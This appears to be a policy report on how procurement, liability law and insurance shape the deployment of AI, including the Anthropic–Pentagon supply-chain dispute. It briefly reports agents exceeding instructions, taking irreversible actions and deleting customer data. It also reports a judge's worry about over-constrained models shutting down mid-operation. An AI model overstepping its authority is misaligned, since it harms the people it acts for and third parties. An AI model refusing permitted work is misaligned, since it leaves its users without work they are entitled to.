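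Anthropic allowed the department more than it allowed ordinary customers. According to the district court, the department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms forbade two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce either limit through its software because it could not monitor the department's use of Claude Gov or intervene in it.

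In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

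Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to the department. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

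The department objected in principle to a supplier setting limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the broadest version of the government's argument, that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to wage war, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

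The Pentagon and Anthropic might both have accepted having a person judge each strike. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But the Pentagon can rewrite that directive on its own, while it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how autonomous Claude should be and partly about who could change that later.

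Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts as a possible source of spying or sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. That afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The department still wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Anthropic's court papers, as recorded in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

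Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The San Francisco case concerned section 3252, a military contracting statute, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied the statute. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin thought officials had undercut this argument by threatening to compel Anthropic to supply the model and by telling the company, after the designation, "we are very close" to a contract. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the department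 free to buy from someone else.

The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, rejecting the claim of retaliation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

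Anthropic could not switch Claude Gov off, so the danger Katsas described must come from how the model behaves, or from what Anthropic might build into later versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he called the model "still unpredictable" at the May hearing. That is a fair worry about any language model, so it does not explain why the department should designate one developer and buy from its rivals, unless a developer's stated limits make its models more likely to fail when soldiers need them. The government offered little evidence of such a link in San Francisco, where Lin described its entire rationale as a four-page memorandum.

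Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and its history as concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

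Congress has also considered changes. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by late July, next year's defence spending bill contained language to stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). These requirements would add a safeguard but would not settle who decides on military uses.

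The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. In September, Constantin writes, its chief technology officer said that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off them and expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the replacements are also frontier models, which their makers have adapted for military use. The switch therefore frees the department from Anthropic's limits on autonomy and surveillance while preserving its access to frontier capability. The Intercept, in a companion piece to Biddle's, reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no".

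A presidential memorandum in June went further than the contract terms by requiring vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on. On its face, this covers changes that make a model safer, so a developer that found a dangerous flaw might have to ask before tightening a guardrail. GSA's notice rule for civilian agencies instead concerns changes that weaken guardrails, and it lets vendors report them afterwards.

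### How much a federal contract is worth

Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was at most 0.7% of the company's revenue, which it put at an annual rate of $14 billion when it raised money in February 2026. In Hao and Merrill's profit formula, a developer's training spending falls in proportion to the demand it loses, so losing the contract would cut that spending by less than 1%. At the current pace, training computation grows by that much in under two days.

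The total federal share was larger, because contractors and cloud companies also sold Claude to the government. There is no public figure for the total, but if it were 5%, the same reasoning would give a delay of about 12 days. Civilian sales brought in little at first, since Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 in August 2025. Developers accept such prices hoping for later business, so the government's influence over them may depend more on expected contracts than on current ones.

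The ban on contractors was a far bigger threat to Anthropic than the loss of the contract. If courts had let it stand, every company that sells to the military would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for ordinary office work. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and by September it said the designation had already cost it billions. A loss of $1 billion would be five times the maximum value of its military contract. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott" and found Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

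Hegseth used the government's power over its contractors' purchases to punish Anthropic for keeping safeguards, but a government could also use that power to demand them. The surviving designation excludes Anthropic from the military contracts it covers, which gives other developers a reason to accept "all lawful uses" before a dispute begins. Even so, Anthropic has continued to release frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

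### Requiring audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that government buyers require audits in which independent auditors use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The paper grades audits from AAL-1, a time-limited examination of particular systems, to AAL-4, a continuous check meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive its auditors. These audits would cover matters that GSA's tests leave out, such as whether a developer follows its own safety procedures and how it uses unreleased models. Federal buyers already do something similar for cloud computing, where independent assessors check a provider's security before agencies use its services.

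The effect of such a requirement depends on how much a developer earns from federal sales. A hypothetical developer that sells $100 million a year to federal agencies, and keeps half of that after the cost of running its models, would pay $10 million for an audit to protect the $50 million a year it earns from those sales. But suppose the auditors insisted on delaying a new model that would have sold at a rate of $3 billion a year. If the delay lasted a month and customers bought from rivals in the meantime, the developer would lose about $125 million at the same margin and would do better to give up its federal sales. On these figures, purchasing rules could get the developer to accept an audit and modest changes that follow from it, but not a month's delay.

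A developer with no interest in government work could avoid the audit unless the law required one. GSA's final clause is weaker than the paper's proposal. It requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors and to document how they did so. This may give a prime contractor a reason to ask a developer for an audit report, but it does not oblige the developer to have one.

### The European Union's model clauses

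European public buyers can choose to use model contract clauses for AI, the latest edition of which was published in March 2025 through a buyers' network that the European Commission supports. One set of clauses covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a public service, and a lighter set covers other systems. Under the high-risk set, the supplier agrees to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, supply technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The buyer can audit whether the supplier complies.

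Under the European clauses, the buyer writes into the contract an "intended purpose" and the context in which it will use the system. The supplier assesses the risks of that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and can object that any other use lies outside the contract. GSA's March draft would instead have licensed any lawful purpose, so an agency could have moved a system from summarising letters to screening visa applicants without the vendor's agreement. Neither approach limits how capable the system can be. A European city can buy the most capable model on the market if the supplier documents it and the city's staff can supervise it.

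The European clauses would not have decided a dispute like Anthropic's, because the EU's AI Act, on which they are modelled, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, with no designation to challenge in court and no regulator to appeal to.

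## Liability for companies that deploy AI

A government agency can write its conditions into a contract, but the people an AI system harms often have no contract with the company that runs it. If a company's agent corrupts another firm's records or turns down a qualified job applicant, liability law determines who bears the loss. A deployer that expects to pay may add precautions or give up the more autonomous or capable system, depending partly on the legal rule.

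### Care and activity

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that both rules can make people careful, but only strict liability also makes them consider how much of a risky activity to undertake.

In his driving example, a motorist who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road owes nothing under negligence to a pedestrian he hits anyway. He therefore considers only his own enjoyment when deciding whether to go out, and he drives too much. Under strict liability he pays after every such accident, so he drives carefully and also gives up trips that are worth less to him than the risk. If he drives a taxi, strict liability raises his fares by the expected cost of accidents, and passengers take fewer rides.

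*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) models a motorist who spends x on care for each trip and, with probability p(x), has an accident that does harm h. Strict liability and negligence both lead him to choose the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability he pays for both the care and the expected harm, while under negligence a court requires that level of care and excuses anyone who meets it. An extra trip therefore costs him x + p(x)h under strict liability but only x under negligence. The difference, p(x)h, is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, and it could be large for an AI agent that can move money or alter records.

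Shavell suggests that negligence law considers only how carefully people do something, not how much they do it, because courts would struggle to determine the right amount. A judge can assess whether a motorist was speeding, but hardly whether the journey was worth making. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes the same limit for AI in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Under current US law, a victim must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and not deploying the system does not count.

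### An agent or a drafting tool

A firm might be choosing between two AI systems. An agent that acts alone would save it $200,000 a year, with a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs other people $15 million. A system that only drafts, leaving staff to act, would save $120,000 a year, with a 0.1% chance of the same loss. The expected loss is $150,000 a year for the agent and $15,000 for the drafting system. The table shows the firm's average savings after it pays any damages it owes.

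| What the firm has to pay | Agent | Drafting system | The firm picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it took reasonable care (negligence) | $200,000 | $120,000 | Agent |
| The whole loss (strict liability) | $50,000 | $105,000 | Drafting system |
| Only the $5 million it owns (strict liability) | $150,000 | $115,000 | Agent |

The last row shows a firm that is what Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) calls judgment proof. A firm with $5 million treats a $15 million loss as a $5 million one, because it cannot pay more. The paper's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could do billions of dollars of damage. In the AI example, any firm with less than about $8.9 million to lose picks the agent, unless it has to insure against the whole loss at a premium that matches the risk. Strict liability therefore restrains large companies more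 than small ones.

Strict liability also has less effect when victims don't sue. If victims recover only half of their losses on average, the agent is worth $125,000 to a large firm and the drafting system $112,500, so the firm switches back to the agent. On these figures, strict liability changes the firm's choice only if victims recover at least 59% of their losses.

Where strict liability does change the choice, the firm gives up autonomy but not necessarily capability, since both systems could run on the same frontier model. Strict liability could even make the firm want a better model. If a new model halved the agent's chance of a disastrous mistake, the agent would be worth $125,000 under strict liability and would beat the drafting system. Under negligence, a firm that already meets the standard of care would pay nothing extra for that improvement. Like the wholesaler with its refund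 claims, the firm might also keep the agent and add checks. If these cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance of a loss to 0.2%, the agent would be worth $110,000.

The table's first row assumes that a court treats the choice of an agent as activity, which negligence does not restrict. A court might instead treat human approval as a precaution. Switching to drafting costs the firm $80,000 in savings and avoids $135,000 in expected harm, so a judge who weighed the two would find the firm careless for using the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm an agent could do at scale without human review. It concludes that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. If courts agree, negligence could reduce autonomy too, but they would still have little reason to find a company careless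 for buying a capable model and supervising it well.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its website's chatbot accurate. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused a refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission".

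Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake, 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. Ordinary negligence law makes the deployer liable in such a case. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision offers little guidance on how much testing would have been enough. To avoid the same mistake, a company could check the chatbot's answers against its own policies or buy a model that reads those policies more reliably.

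In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen applications. The applicants say that the software disproportionately rejected older people, disabled people and members of some racial groups. Federal job discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In 2024, a federal court in California accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent, because they had delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the ruling depended heavily on how much Workday's software decided by itself.

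In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused most of the company's latest request to dismiss the case in mid-2026. Lawyers at Duane Morris describe that ruling as mainly procedural, and no court has decided whether Workday is liable. Workday argues that the age discrimination law does not protect applicants from unintended disparities. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

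If the applicants win, the vendor would pay, and employers could still be sued over their own hiring. Vendors would then have a reason to sell tools that sort applications for a recruiter instead of tools that reject people outright. That would reduce the tools' autonomy without affecting the quality of their underlying models.

California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46, better known as AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts points out. A defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was at fault. AB 316 therefore does not decide who is liable. A victim can sue the developer, the deployer or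 both, but still has to prove a case against each.

Proving foreseeability is a serious obstacle to holding a defendant liable for what its AI agent did. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that its user often cannot foresee them. The paper predicts that this defence will weaken as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this has already happened, because published incidents show deployed agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions.

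Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care and assess the systems' impact every year. The state postponed the Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay its own AI Act.

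Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Deployers will have to tell people beforehand that an automated system will help make an important decision about them, explain any unfavourable result, and offer human review to those who ask. The law drops the earlier act's duty of care, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A deployer that breaks the rules therefore pays the state, not the person it turned down. The right to human review reduces a system's autonomy only when someone requests a review.

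Colorado also changed how companies share a loss. The old law allowed joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole loss from any one responsible company. The new law uses comparative fault, so each company pays only its own share. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Suppose a court attributes 70% of a $1 million loss to a deployer that has gone bankrupt. Under the old rule the victim could have collected the full $1 million from the developer, but the new rule limits that to $300,000.

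The European Union relies on regulation for deployers and strict liability for producers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it appears dangerous. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A deployer that breaches these duties will owe a fine to the authorities.

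The Act gives victims no right to damages, so they must rely on national fault or contract law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Producers will face a stricter rule within days. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault, and it counts software and AI systems as products. It applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026, a date that an official correction moved forward by a day (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. In September, Baird (2026) counted three that had done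 so and twelve with draft legislation.

Under the directive, a developer is liable even for defects that arise as its system keeps learning after the sale. If a claimant has shown damage and the developer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes that the system was defective. A deployer pays only if it takes on the role of manufacturer, for instance by substantially modifying the system. The directive covers injury, including psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not Moffatt's overpriced ticket or a lost job offer. Developers will probably raise their prices to reflect the risk of the harms it covers, as taxi drivers do in Shavell's example, and deployers would then buy somewhat less.

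A rule about defects suits an AI system that malfunctions as a tool better than an agent that plans a long task badly. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes assigning fault to whoever planned the harmful action, and applying strict liability instead where no record of the planning survives. In one of its cases, the developer pays because the AI system did the planning, much as an independent contractor would. This would give developers a strong reason to limit what their agents can do, but it could tempt a deployer to give an agent more freedom so that the developer bears the loss.

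### What vendors' contracts leave with the deployer

A deployer that has paid a victim will often want to recover the money from the company whose model made the mistake, but software contracts usually make this difficult. Vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer at the previous year's fees and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. If the firm in the example pays $60,000 a year for the agent that causes the $15 million loss, such a cap limits its claim to $60,000, or 0.4% of the loss.

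Many contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses and legal costs. AI vendors often indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, and customers often indemnify the vendor against claims arising from how they use the model. If an AI agent makes a mistake, the customer that deployed it may therefore have to pay the vendor's legal costs as well as its own.

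Shavell's 1980 article suggests when a seller's liability to its customers affects how safe it makes its product. If customers know how risky each seller's product is, they count the risk as part of the price, and a seller gains by making its product safer even if it owes no damages. If customers know only the average risk, as with food poisoning in restaurants, a careful seller cannot charge more than a careless one and has no reason to take care unless it is liable. A company buying an AI agent is probably closer to the customer who knows only the average, since developers publish little about how often their agents cause serious losses. If so, capping the developer's liability leaves the deployer to bear losses above the cap and gives the developer little reason to prevent them.

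Contracts between companies cannot take away the right of someone outside the contract to sue. Mobley can pursue Workday regardless of what its customers agreed to, and Reed Smith notes that developers cannot use contract terms to avoid liability under the European directive. The directive does not appear to stop a developer from using an indemnity to recover what it paid a victim from a business customer. In Colorado, a developer may be able to avoid some liability by describing its product's intended uses narrowly.

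### Tying liability to capability

None of these laws makes a company pay more because its AI is more capable. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes such a rule in *Keep the Future Human*. He would treat creating and operating AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that also covers the use of explosives. Companies would be strictly liable, and a victim could collect the whole loss from any responsible company. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

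A company would face only ordinary fault-based liability if its system lacked at least one of the three qualities. The system could be "weak" (roughly below human experts at its intended tasks), "narrow" (with a fixed and limited set of tasks) or "passive" (with very little ability to act without a person). The same would apply to systems that use little computation or come with strong guarantees of safety. An official agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve most of these claims. Aguirre wants companies not to build systems that combine all three qualities until they can show that such systems are safe.

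For a company buying AI, the effect would depend on how regulators applied the word "passive". Aguirre's definition requires a system to remain passive even after modest modification. A frontier model that only drafts letters might fail that test, because a programmer could connect it to a payment system in an afternoon. The company would then need a less capable or narrower model to avoid strict liability. If regulators instead judged the system as the company runs it, the company could keep the frontier model and give up only autonomy.

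Without new legislation, courts might not class AI among the dangerous activities that carry strict liability. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that US courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that requiring them to be uncommon is a mistake. As long as courts keep that requirement, the case for strict liability will weaken as companies use agents more.

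Weil also wants strict liability, but his main concern is losses too large for anyone to pay. He points out in the magazine Noema that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it could be. Joint liability helps only a little, because combining several companies' assets increases the amount victims could collect less than tenfold.

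Weil proposes using punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, to charge companies in advance for disasters after which nobody could collect. This would extend an economic reason courts already have for awarding them. Shavell's 2005 survey recommends doubling the damages when a polluter gets caught only half the time, so that the expected payment equals the harm.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million accident, and a one in ten million chance of causing a related disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100,000 a year. To make the company bear that cost, a court would add $10 million in punitive damages to the $2 million whenever the smaller accident occurred. In Weil's version, the extra payment also depends on whether the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would make the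 disaster less likely too. If they wouldn't, the company could avoid the punitive damages without reducing the risk of disaster.

US courts would have to change their rules to do this, because they award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it would also let companies know the rule before the first accident.

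Weil's liability proposal depends on small accidents that give warning of large ones. He concedes that liability will probably not deter the worst dangers if they arrive without such warnings, and that companies might learn to suppress the small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that liability cannot make a leading company pay for the risks its rivals take when they rush to catch up.

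Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept that liability can help with frontier AI, but mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that companies impose risks on other people. His argument is stronger for accidents whose victims can be compensated than for disasters, where the $12 million bill in the calculation above would bankrupt a company with $5 million.

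For that reason, Weil would also require companies that train or deploy advanced AI to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company could proceed only if an insurer offered it a policy it could afford. This would tie a company's costs to capability more directly than any current law does, and a cautious insurer would assess the danger even where the company's managers underrate it. Insurers would also have to price disasters that have never happened.

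## Insurers and AI risk

An insurer that covers a company for its AI system's mistakes has to pay for them, so it has a reason to care how the company uses the system. It can refuse to cover some uses, or charge more for the risky ones. It can also set conditions, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000, and reject a claim if the company ignored them. It can inspect the system before selling the policy and while the policy runs.

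Many businesses would struggle to trade without insurance, because customers often refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with a case in which the loss of insurance sharply reduced a country's oil exports.

### Tankers without cover

In 2012 the United States and its European allies used insurance to cut Iran's oil exports. Tanker owners buy protection and indemnity insurance, which covers spills, collisions and damage to ports, and nearly all major oil terminals turn away ships that lack it. Sanctions made this insurance unavailable to most tankers carrying Iranian crude. Without it, owners could not unload the oil abroad, so they stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

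Insurance was not the only cause, since the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in the same year. Japan kept some tankers sailing by guaranteeing their liabilities itself. The case still shows that losing cover can make companies stop an activity if somebody checks for cover, as the terminals did.

CSIS argues that insurers are coming to determine whether businesses can use AI, since for many American businesses an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". But a company does not have to prove that its AI agent is insured before using it. If its insurer stops covering AI, the company can keep using the agent and bear the losses itself, unless its customers or lenders start asking specifically about AI cover.

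### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Most insurance for AI mistakes comes from policies that do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Insurers had set no price for that risk. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so gains if businesses stop relying on silent cover.

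Insurers have begun to remove AI risk from their coverage. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published forms that exclude generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three forms for general liability policies, which cover a business against claims from outsiders.

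| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

By 2026 more than 60 insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions. In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July, 2,369 of them already in force. A year earlier there had been none.

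These figures count filings rather than policies, so they do not show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Jergler, expects the extent to become clear only as customers renew their policies.

CG 40 47 is worded so broadly that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose coverage for a later claim about that job, even if people did everything else. A form from the insurer W.R. Berkley goes further and excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation of AI use might be enough to exclude a claim. In October John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

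Exclusions this broad give a company no reason to choose a weaker model or have staff approve more of the model's actions. The builder loses the same cover whether a free chatbot drafted the estimate or a frontier agent ran the whole project. Avoiding generative AI altogether would keep the cover, but a builder who already uses it on every job loses no more cover by using it more heavily.

ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. If these apply only to systems that act without approval, a company could keep its cover by having a person approve each action, so the exclusions would reduce the autonomy of deployed systems.

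Some older policies already favour less autonomous systems, though probably by accident. A cyber policy may cover the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, which could exclude an AI agent. Such a policy would more easily cover a clerk who sends a bad AI-written draft than an agent that deletes a customer's database. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) compared seven types of policy with 15 AI risks and found that autonomous actions were among the largest gaps in coverage, because insurers rarely pay for them unless there was also a security breach.

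An analysis adapted from work by the broker Aon in 2023 compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy. By CSIS's count, 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That count can overstate the gaps in cover, because many of those combinations would never have provided it. An employment policy, for example, is not expected to pay for a product recall. A business needs only one policy that covers each risk, but that is becoming harder to find. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers separately narrowing cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies, often by changing a definition, which can leave a loss covered by none of them.

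### What the specialists check

A small group of insurers sells policies that cover AI explicitly. Munich Re has offered one since 2018. Its experts examine a customer's AI system and base the price on the system's error rate. Munich Re and the customer agree on how accurate the system should be at a given job, and the policy pays if it does worse. For example, if a lender's screening tool is supposed to misjudge at most 2% of mortgage applications but misjudges 5%, the lender could claim its losses without waiting for anyone to sue.

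AIUC insures companies for up to $50 million each. A customer must first pass an audit against AIUC-1, the insurer's own standard for the safety and reliability of agents, and outside testers re-examine the system every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, took out an AIUC policy in February 2026. Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's syndicates, insures customers for up to $25 million and covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms or generates false information. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI.

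AXA XL covers generative AI only for companies that build or run their own models. Far more businesses use someone else's model, such as ChatGPT, and they may not qualify. To cover them, an insurer would have to assess a model that neither it nor the insured company can inspect.

Ordinary deployers now have more options for cover. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that Coalition, a cyber insurer, added AI cover to its policies a few weeks later. Both insurers are making autonomous AI easier to insure, while ISO is considering excluding it.

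None of these specialists appears to have published a premium or condition that depends on a model's general capability. Munich Re's price depends on how often a system fails at one job, so a more capable model could be cheaper to insure. Autonomy could affect prices more directly. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's research body, lists restrictions on use among the conditions an insurer might impose. Kenneally proposes basing levels of cover on how complex a system is and how widely a company deploys it, and requiring human oversight when the stakes are high. Trout and colleagues would base premiums on a system's test results, specifications, safeguards and sector.

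Very capable models can also be hard to assess because their developers restrict access to them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted release and worn-out public benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer might charge more to cover a company using such a model, but the higher premium would reflect how little the insurer knows about the model.

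The specialist market for AI insurance is still small. Deloitte predicts it could be worth $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032, less than 2% of what American firms expected to spend on AI in 2026. Premiums on that scale would barely change the overall cost of AI. But they could affect which system a company picks if insurers charge more to cover one than another.

### Insuring an agent or a drafting tool

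Suppose the firm choosing between an agent and a drafting system under strict liability can also buy insurance against the $15 million loss. The agent saves the firm $200,000 and the drafting system saves it $120,000. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $150,000 a year for the agent and $15,000 for the drafting system. Spending $60,000 on checks would lower the agent's premium to $30,000.

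| What the insurer can tell | Agent | Agent with checks | Drafting system | The firm picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents from drafting systems, but not whether checks are in place | $50,000 | −$10,000 | $105,000 | Drafting system |
| Nothing, so it charges $80,000 for any system | $120,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | Agent |
| Both the type of system and the checks | $50,000 | $110,000 | $105,000 | Agent with checks |

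The figures are the firm's savings after paying for the premium and any checks. If the insurer can recognise an agent but cannot verify the checks, the firm gives up autonomy. If the insurer can do both, the firm can keep the agent's autonomy and add safeguards, so better inspection can lead to more autonomous systems. If the insurer can do neither, insurance makes the agent more attractive. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

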